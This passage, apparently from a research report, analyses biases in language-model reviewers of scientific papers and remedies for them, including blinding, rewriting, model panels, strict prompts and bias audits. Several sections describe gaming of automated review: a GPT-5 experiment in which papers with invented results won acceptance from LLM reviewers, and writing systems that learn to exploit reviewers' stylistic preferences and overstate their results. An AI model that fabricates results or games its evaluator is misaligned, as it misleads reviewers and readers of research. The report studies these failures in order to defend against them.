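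Models also influenced ICML papers before anyone reviewed them. ICML offered authors feedback from Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which commented on about 4,500 papers in January 2026, a number equal to about 18% of submissions. Reviewers could not see the feedback, but they could use another model to help them read a paper revised on the tool's advice. Policy B limits that use by forbidding reviewers to ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses.

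### How a small bonus changes who gets in

Suppose half of a conference's submissions are machine-written, and they are as good as the human-written half. Scores in each group follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The conference accepts the top quarter, and the reviewer adds 0.3 to the score of every machine-written paper.

The acceptance threshold t must satisfy

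½ × P(Z > t − 0.3) + ½ × P(Z > t) = 0.25

where Z is a paper's score without the bonus. The solution is t = 0.83. A human-written paper must reach 0.83 unaided, which 20% do. A machine-written paper needs only 0.53, which 30% reach. About 60% of the accepted papers are then machine-written. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others vary the bonus and the acceptance rate.

| Bonus | Papers accepted | Machine-written papers accepted | Human-written papers accepted | Machine-written share of accepted papers |
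|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 29.7% | 20.3% | 59.5% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 26.6% | 23.4% | 53.2% |
| 0.3 | 2% | 2.7% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 2.2% | 1.8% | 56.0% |

The same bonus matters more when selection is stricter, as when a conference chooses award candidates or a research system keeps only a few of its ideas.

The bonus at real conferences may be much smaller than 0.3 standard deviations. In their within-paper comparison, Sharma and colleagues found an extra advantage of about 0.1 points for LLM-assisted papers, which could have been due to chance. Individual ICLR ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the bonus is about 0.06 standard deviations. If it applied to every review, acceptance rates would be roughly 26% for LLM-assisted papers and 24% for others.

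The calculation also assumes that every paper faces the same bias. If unbiased people wrote half the reviews, the average bonus would be half as large. If machine-written papers were weaker on average, a bonus might make up for only part of the difference.

### Choosing the best of ten drafts

An automated system can also write several drafts and keep the one its reviewer scores highest. Suppose that

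score = quality + style + noise

where "style" means anything the reviewer rewards that is not merit. The three parts are independent and normally distributed, and so are the drafts. Compared with an average draft, the winner of n drafts gains, in each part,

m_n × variance of that part / standard deviation of the total score

Here m_n is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For ten drafts, m_n is 1.54.

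If quality has a standard deviation of 1 and style and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the total has a standard deviation of √(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 1.22. Quality then gains 1.54 × 1/1.22 = 1.26, and style gains 1.54 × 0.25/1.22 = 0.31. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Standard deviations (quality, style, noise) | Quality gain | Style gain | Noise gain | Score gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
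| 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.88 |
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.26 | 2.31 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.13 |

In the first case, selection mostly works, although a third of the increase in score does not reflect better research. In the second, the score rises more but quality rises less. The third case resembles a system that rewrites one set of results ten times. The drafts hardly differ in quality, so the choice among them depends mostly on style and luck.

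Writing more drafts does not help with this problem, because it raises m_n without changing the ratio of the gain in quality to the gain in style. A second review would remove the gain from noise, but the gain from style would remain if the reviewer had the same preferences.

The formula would be too optimistic if better style tended to come with worse science. For example, a draft that leaves out a necessary caveat may score higher because it sounds more confident. Selecting drafts by score could then reduce scientific quality, an effect the formula leaves out.

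### Scores as rewards and papers as training data

Choosing a draft by its score doesn't change the model that wrote it, but training on the scores has a lasting effect on how the model writes. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the model can no longer find ways to improve quality, its outputs will differ mostly in style, as in the last row of the table, and further training will mainly reward style.

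Developers have already built parts of this loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 sources, describe several examples:

- CycleResearcher uses automated reviews to guide the revision of papers.
- SPARK trains an evaluator on conference reviews and uses it to filter new research ideas.
- Scientific Judge learns preferences based on citations, and its scores then serve as the training reward for Scientific Thinker, which proposes ideas.

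The last example shows that a learned judge of research has already been used as a reward. But models evaluated most of Scientific Thinker's ideas, so it is hard to tell whether the ideas improved or only came to suit the judges.

Accepted papers can also pass a reviewer's bias on to later models through training data. Dolma, a collection of text used to train the language model OLMo, contains tens of millions of scholarly papers. In the acceptance example above, machine-written papers were half of the submissions but about 60% of the accepted papers. A model trained on the accepted papers would therefore have a larger share of machine-written text in its training data than one trained on all submissions.

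A reviewer trained to predict the conference's decisions could also learn the bias. The conference accepted 30% of machine-written papers and only 20% of the others, so the reviewer might treat machine-written style as a sign of merit. Training it on real reviews could also make it more lenient, since many of those reviews are LLM-assisted.

This second route is still mostly hypothetical. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which repeatedly training models on generated text made the models' output less diverse. They found no study that traces a particular machine-written paper or review into a model's training data and shows that it changed a later paper or decision.

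### Favorable reviews for papers without experiments

Using models to both write and review research is most dangerous if the reviewer cannot recognize worthless research. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 write papers with invented results, without running any real experiments. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers averaged the three models' scores.

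The researchers set two acceptance thresholds using 200 real ICLR 2025 submissions. The stricter one matched ICLR's 32% acceptance rate as closely as possible. The reviewers were given six sets of fabricated papers and, depending on the set, accepted 32% to 67% of them at the stricter threshold and 49% to 82% at the looser one. By this standard, the fabricated papers did at least as well as typical real submissions.

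The reviewers sometimes flagged a problem and still gave a high score. When o3 raised a concern about a paper's integrity, it gave an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the set. The rates for o4-mini were 50% to 100%, but these are very uncertain because it raised so few concerns.

Asking the models to check explicitly for fabrication did not solve this. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 generated papers, the share that the models flagged with at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. This suggests that the models' warnings had little influence on their scores. It does not show that the check helped fabricated papers, because some of the additional acceptances may have been real ones.

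No people reviewed the papers, so the experiment does not show that human reviewers would have done better. The three reviewing models are also old, and they could not run code or request data. But GPT-5 wrote without feedback from them, and a system that revised its papers to raise these reviewers' scores might have scored even higher.

### An arms race between authors and reviewers

In their September 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues argue that writing and reviewing systems increasingly develop in response to each other. They divide the process into six parts:

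1. AI makes papers cheaper and faster to produce.
2. Conferences and reviewers use AI to handle the larger number of papers.
3. Authors learn what AI reviewers reward and adapt to it.
4. Conferences respond with detectors, rules and penalties.
5. Some authors and reviewers evade these controls, while others suffer from false accusations or extra work.
6. The resulting papers, reviews and decisions become material for later AI systems.

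The use of models to write papers affects human reviewers most directly. Submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT, and much of the increase came from manuscripts that a detector rated as heavily AI-assisted. Submissions to ICLR, by one estimate, grew by 25% a year before ChatGPT and 59% a year afterward. AI may not have caused all of either increase, since machine learning was also growing quickly for other reasons.

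More submissions make it harder to keep people involved in reviewing. If a conference receives twice as many papers but has the same number of experts, it must give each expert more papers or, as Agents4Science did, let models do more of the selection.

The evidence for the other parts is uneven. Experiments have repeatedly shown that rewriting a paper can raise the score a model gives it, and conferences have changed their rules. But Wang and colleagues found few studies that track how authors adapt after a new rule. "Arms race" therefore describes a plausible sequence whose steps researchers have documented mostly in separate studies.

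### What can correct the loop from outside

Real experiments limit how much a biased reviewer can mislead a research system. The AI Scientist runs its own code, so a method that does not work should produce poor results however well the system describes it. The paper that passed workshop review reported a negative result. But experiments help only if the code tests the intended idea and the paper reports the results accurately. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the system's common failures.

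Other researchers can also check the finished work. Wang and colleagues describe a randomized study in which 103 teams assessed whether published research was reproducible. Human-only and AI-assisted teams performed similarly, at 94% and 91%, while AI-led teams reached about 37%. The result supports the view that people can correct problems that arise when models both write and review research, but suggests that models cannot yet take over this checking.

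Critical review can also expose weak machine-written papers. The Fully Automated Research System (FARS) produced 166 complete papers in a public test. In 282 structured reviews of 140 of these papers, the average score was 3.17 on an ICLR-style scale, and only 11.4% of the papers averaged 6 or more.

The bias toward machine-written papers that drives the loop may also be small. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of special favor toward LLM-assisted papers in conference reviews from 2024 and 2025, and two newer models scored even confident machine rewrites below the originals. If newer models mark down machine-written text, a system trained on their scores would learn to avoid that style.

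A writing system can adapt to any stable preference its reviewer has, not only a preference for machine-written text. Models from 2026 still penalized cautious wording and rewarded favorable framing of the evidence, so a writing system could still learn to overstate its results even if reviewers favored machine-written papers less.

Outside checks are also much better at catching bad papers that get through than at recovering good ones that were rejected. If a published result is false, another team may fail to reproduce it. But if an evaluator such as SPARK's filters out a good idea, nobody writes the paper, so there is no result to reproduce.

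## Which remedies reduce these biases?

Removing authors' names is the most direct remedy for affiliation bias, although models can sometimes work out who wrote a paper. It does not reduce a preference for confident or machine-written prose. Rewording the text and changing the instructions have reduced some biases in experiments on short answers, but have not removed them. Averaging several models' scores helps little when the models all share a bias, so a conference has to test the LLM reviewer it plans to use.

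### Removing names and affiliations

Blinding removes the author line, so the reviewer doesn't see whether a paper comes from a famous university. This has worked with human reviewers. In a randomized trial at a leading economics journal, cited by Howell and colleagues, double-blind review lowered acceptance rates for authors from top-ranked institutions.

Deleting the authors' names may not hide who wrote a paper if the model's training data included its title and authors. Howell and colleagues removed the authors' names and all references to the journal from ten PNAS articles. GPT-4o-mini still correctly named the authors for six, although it had no internet access and its training data ended before the journal published the articles. The researchers explain that preprints and media coverage had already put the titles and names in the training data. They then altered the titles and abstracts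 and checked that the model could no longer identify any of the authors.

A conference could reword the copy of each paper that the model reads. But rewording an abstract can by itself raise or lower the paper's score, so this fix could introduce a new error.

Models can also guess who wrote papers they have never seen. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) tested models on papers that came out after their training, giving them only a title, an abstract and five possible authors, one of them real. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the real author first 42% of the time, compared with 11% for 20 graduate researchers who did the same task on machine learning papers.

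The human result is a poor baseline because guessing would be right 20% of the time. The model did about four times as well as the humans, but only about twice as well as chance.

Even that advantage depends on how closely related the candidates' research is. Gloire and Mitra also measured the smallest group of names to which the model gave at least half of its total probability. This group averaged 1.95 names and contained the real author 62% of the time, compared with 39% for the same number of names picked at random. With candidates whose research was more closely related, the group grew to an average of 2.78 names and contained the author 51.5% of the time, compared with 56% for random picks. By this measure, the model's probabilities for those candidates gave no useful information about who wrote the paper.

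A full manuscript contains more clues to its authors' identity than an abstract does. Authors often cite their own earlier work, write in a recognizable style and link to code stored under their own names. Li and colleagues therefore removed names, affiliations, acknowledgments and identifying links before their rhetoric experiment, then checked the PDFs by hand. A reviewing model that can search the web needs a further restriction, since it may find a preprint that names the authors.

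Neither study tested whether recognizing an author changes the score. Howell and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o-mini could identify the authors, and Gloire and Mitra supplied a list of candidates. An LLM reviewer gets no such prompting and may never recognize the author. Researchers could test for an effect by scoring papers before and after altering the details that reveal the authors, with a neutral rewording as a control.

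Blinding can't remove biases in how models respond to prose, because it leaves the prose unchanged. The papers in the rhetoric experiment were all anonymous, yet their scores changed when their claims became bolder or more cautious.

### Rewriting every paper in one style

Text normalization rewrites all submissions into a common style before review. If a model favors its own wording, this should remove the advantage of papers written that way.

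Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this idea on questions about long texts. Each model chose one of four answers and explained its choice. A judge then compared its own answer with another model's in cases where exactly one of the two was right. The researchers counted self-preference as harmful when the judge chose its own wrong answer.

A separate model first replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges correctly chose the other model's answer when their own was wrong.

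| Judge | Original wording | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

Thirty human annotators compared 500 pairs and found no difference in quality, so the edits did not seem to make the answers worse. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had written neither answer. Together, these results are good evidence that wording contributes to self-preference. But the gains were small, and three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

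The edits also made judges less accurate when their own answers were right. Across all questions, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for the other three, by 2.8 percentage points in the case of DeepSeek-V3.

The second experiment removed much more of the difference in style by having the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's wording. Harmful self-preference rose again instead of falling further. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once the style is the same, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with.

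That explanation fits the earlier finding that judges often repeat the mistakes they made as authors. Another possible cause is that a judge weakens an argument it thinks is wrong when paraphrasing it. A third model should have paraphrased both answers to rule this out.

The result suggests that normalizing a research paper can hide who or what wrote it but can't remove the reviewer's own beliefs. A model that believes a certain method works will still prefer papers that use it. Some of this preference is legitimate, because a reviewer has to use its beliefs to judge whether a claim is correct. Mahbub and Feng therefore suggest aiming to stop judges from relying too heavily on their existing beliefs.

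Papers are also harder to rewrite safely than short answers. Mahbub and Feng restyled computer programs too, and could run each new version to confirm that it gave the same output. They discarded the roughly 2% that failed. A paper's prose can't be checked this way. When people compared papers before and after the rewriting in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, which was meant to change only presentation, they found that the main claims had often changed.

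Hedges are a particular problem. If the normalizing model removes "may" from a cautious paper, the paper claims more than the original did, but if every hedge stays, the paper will still lose points.

The normalizing model also has its own style, and reviewing models from the same developer may give that style higher scores. Suppose a conference uses two models from one developer, one to rewrite the papers and the other to score them. If every paper ends up equally close to the preferred style, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. But papers that this developer's models helped to write will need few changes, while the others will need many and so risk more mistakes. Using a different developer's model for the rewriting would reduce the rise in scores but not the uneven risk of mistakes.

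Standardizing a paper's formatting is safer than standardizing its wording, because removing bullet points and bold type doesn't have to change its claims. Conferences that require a common template already standardize some of the formatting.

### Averaging several models

Instead of changing the papers, a conference can have several models review each one and average their scores. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each of k models has errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two models have correlation r, then

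variance of the average error = (σ²/k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table shows the typical size of the average error, its standard deviation, when σ is 1.

| Number of models | Unrelated errors (r = 0) | Related errors (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.64 |

With unrelated errors, a large panel becomes very accurate. With a correlation of 0.4, the error never falls below 0.63, however many models join.

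This formula describes errors that differ from paper to paper. A consistent preference for some feature follows a simpler rule:

bias of the average score = average of the models' biases

Averaging scores from a panel of models removes a bias only if the models' biases cancel out. For example, if a paper's confident writing changes three models' scores by +0.4, 0 and −0.4 points, the average stays the same. If it raises all three scores, by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points, the average rises by 0.3, and adding a hundred similar models would not reduce that increase.

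When language models review whole manuscripts, their biases mostly point the same way, so averaging their scores would not cancel the biases out. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested six models, and all of them scored the confident version of a paper higher than the hedged one, by between 0.14 and 0.78 points. A panel that averaged the six scores would favor the confident version by 0.40 points. A conference would do better to use GPT-5.5 alone, which had the smallest gap.

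Li and colleagues also found that their five reviewers generally preferred the same direction for novelty, evidence and scope. Averaging the five reviewers' scores would leave the 0.59-point average effect of evidence framing unchanged. *BadScientist* averaged three models' scores, and that panel still accepted at least 32% of every set of fabricated papers. All three models came from OpenAI, so a more varied panel might have done better.

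Variety has helped less than one might expect in other tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. Kohli converted the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

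effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Giving better models more weight barely helped.

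Kohli may overstate how often the models were wrong together, because the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, and a model that chose a reasonable minority reading counted as wrong. Still, models also share errors when they compare chatbot answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed.

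The same study shows that counting a panel's votes as independent can make weak evidence look strong. When every vote counted as independent, 79% of samples of 100 answer pairs gave a statistically significant result, compared with 52% when each pair counted once. Likewise, a conference should not treat ten favorable model reviews as ten independent opinions.

Panels are more useful against self-preference, which affects only the model that wrote the text. If one of five reviewers gives a paper it wrote an undeserved 0.5 points, the average rises by only 0.1. Leaving that model out of the panel would remove the bonus, but the conference would need to know which model the authors used.

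### Stricter instructions

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy. In the rhetoric experiment, Li and colleagues repeated every review with a strict prompt that required concrete evidence for high ratings and instructed the model not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. The average score for the rewritten papers fell from 6.30 to 4.93. The order of the papers changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of scores.

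The strict prompt therefore made the models less lenient. Li and colleagues conclude that it did not consistently change their sensitivity to rhetoric. They base this partly on the average effect of all the rewrites, which was close to zero under both prompts. But that average mixes positive and negative versions, which largely cancel out. The gap between the two versions, calculated from the study's averages, is more informative:

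| Feature | Gap under ordinary prompt | Gap under strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Novelty stance | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Technical register | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The two largest effects grew even though the prompt told the models to ignore presentation. A model that checks for concrete evidence may be more influenced by how the authors describe it. The change varied between models, so strict prompts may not always increase the bias, but these figures are no evidence that they reduce it.

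Adjusting the scores afterward has a similar limit. In the formula from the first section, score = a + b × quality + c × feature + chance, a conference can subtract a to remove leniency and divide by b to stretch a compressed scale. The bias then becomes c/b, so if b is 0.5 and c is 0.2 points, it grows to 0.4 points. Stretching the scale makes differences in quality easier to see, but it enlarges the bias by the same factor.

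### Nine strategies compared

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of using a model as a judge, including an ordinary prompt as the baseline. Five models each chose between two chatbot answers or called a tie. To measure bias, Soumik used pairs that deserved a tie, such as the same answer in plain prose and in markdown (text with headings, bullet points and bold type). The score was

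style bias = share of pairs won by markdown − share won by plain prose

The bias toward markdown was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on a smaller set of pairs, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. Position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first, was at most 0.04.

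Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced style bias most consistently, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro, but most of the bias remained. No strategy reliably reduced the preference for longer answers, which three of the five models had.

The largest gain on MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot questions, was in Claude's agreement with human choices. It rose from 58.0% to 69.5% under a strategy that combined step-by-step reasoning, a list of criteria and a second comparison with the answers in reverse order. Under the same strategy, Claude's style bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without becoming less biased, so a conference that picks its prompt by agreement with human scores could easily miss the bias.

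Repeating the comparison with the answers in reverse order also had a drawback. If the judge's choice changed, the result counted as a tie, which was wrong whenever one answer was clearly better. On questions designed to mislead judges, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. LLM reviewers that score one paper at a time do not need this remedy because there is no order to reverse.

### Choosing on one criterion at a time

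Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, aimed their remedy at self-preference. They first had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models, then paired answers whose average scores were within a quarter of a point out of ten. A judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers calculated

self-preference = share of pairs where it chose its own answer both times − baseline

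Self-preference is how often a judge chose its own answer both times, minus a baseline. The baseline is how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased model, chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of cases against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest self-preference, at −22.9 points.

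Subtracting the baseline does not seem to remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the designated one, so a judge that always picks the longer answer will choose the designated one half the time. If that judge also writes long answers, it will choose its own much more often than that, and its preference for length will count as self-preference.

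The remedy required the judge to pick the better answer on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), and the answer that won the most criteria won overall. This reduced the measured bias by an average of 31.5% in four models with a strong bias. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three improved much less, probably by 10% to 20% on average. Step-by-step reasoning, which had reduced the preference for markdown in Soumik's experiment, sometimes made self-preference slightly worse.

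Conference review forms already have separate grades for different criteria, but confident wording still raised the grades for soundness and evidence as well as the overall score. Grading each criterion separately might work better if models compared two papers at a time. That would be a different way of reviewing, though, and Yang and colleagues tested such comparisons only on general chat questions.

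### Testing a reviewer before using it

Remedies work on some models and not others, so a conference needs evidence about its own reviewer and prompt. Howell and colleagues call for routine bias audits. A conference could run one before each reviewing season by repeating the experiment with counterfactual pairs on the exact model and prompt it plans to use. It would decide in advance how large a difference in average score is acceptable, and approve the reviewer only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference is within that limit.

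A small test often finds no significant difference even when the model is biased. If the whole interval must fit inside the limit, an uninformative test counts as a failure.

The number of papers depends on how noisy the model is. Suppose the limit is 0.1 points and the reviewer has no bias at all. With one review per version, the interval is narrow enough if

number of papers > (1.96 × standard deviation of the paired difference / 0.1)²

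Given the noise measured in the October 2026 experiment, GPT-5.5 would need about 180 papers and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 1,200. A model would need more if it had a small real bias or if its bias varied between papers.

Whether a model passes also depends heavily on the limit. GPT-5.5 scored confident papers 0.14 points higher than hedged ones, with an interval of roughly 0.08 to 0.20. The model would fail with a limit of 0.1 points and pass with 0.25. All six models, even GLM-4.7 with its gap of 0.78, would pass with a limit of one point, as used in the 2025 experiment in which GPT-4o reviewed deliberately damaged papers.

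A second limit should cover acceptance decisions, since the same gap in scores matters more near the acceptance threshold. For example, a conference could require that the overall acceptance rate change by no more than one percentage point when the versions are swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would fail, because its acceptance rate was 18 points lower for hedged papers. Gemma 3 would pass despite its larger gap in scores, but only because it accepted nearly everything.

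A conference that tests a language-model reviewer for these biases should also insert real errors into some papers and require their scores to fall. Otherwise, a reviewer that gives every paper a 7 would pass.

Researchers have already run most parts of such a test, though to study models rather than to approve one for a particular conference. The rhetoric experiment cost about $29,000 for more than 4,000 rewritten papers and 42,000 reviews. Testing one reviewer would cost only a fraction of that, which should be manageable. The test would need repeating whenever the developer updates the model.

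### Scoring claims instead of prose

Another approach is to hide the prose from the reviewer that sets the score. A model or a person would turn each paper into a table of its main claims, with the experiment behind each one, the number of runs and the measured result. A separate model would then score the table without seeing the paper. Unlike normalization, this doesn't require rewriting the prose.

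In principle, the approach could reduce several biases at once, because the table has no author line, elegant sentences or repetition. It should also be fairer to cautious authors, because whether they wrote that their method "improves" or "may improve" accuracy matters less if the table gives the measured improvement.

The extraction itself may be biased. A model may copy the comparisons that the authors emphasize and leave out a weak result in an appendix, so favorable framing would still help a paper. A table can also omit the reasoning that makes a theoretical paper valuable. A conference could check for biased extraction by extracting tables from confident and hedged versions of the same papers. If the tables differ in substance, framing still affects the extraction.

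None of the experiments described so far measured how this approach changes a reviewer's biases.

### Leaving close decisions to people

A small bias changes a decision only when a paper is near the acceptance threshold. A conference could therefore let models help with the clear cases and have people decide the borderline ones.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the conference accepts the top quarter, and tests show that no bias shifts a score by more than 0.3. If people decide every paper within 0.3 of the threshold, they handle about 19% of submissions, and no bias could by itself change the result for a paper outside that band. If they decide every paper within 0.6, they handle about 37%. A noisy reviewer needs a wider band, and the method is useless for a reviewer that gives nearly every paper a 6 or 7.

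The band of papers that humans review has to extend below the threshold as well as above it. At Agents4Science, human experts scored only papers that the models had rated highly, so they could not save one that the models had underrated. At AAAI-26, by contrast, people made every decision.

Human reviewers can adopt a model's bias if they read its review first, so they could record their own scores before seeing the model's. Borderline papers should also stay anonymous, because a famous name can influence human reviewers too.
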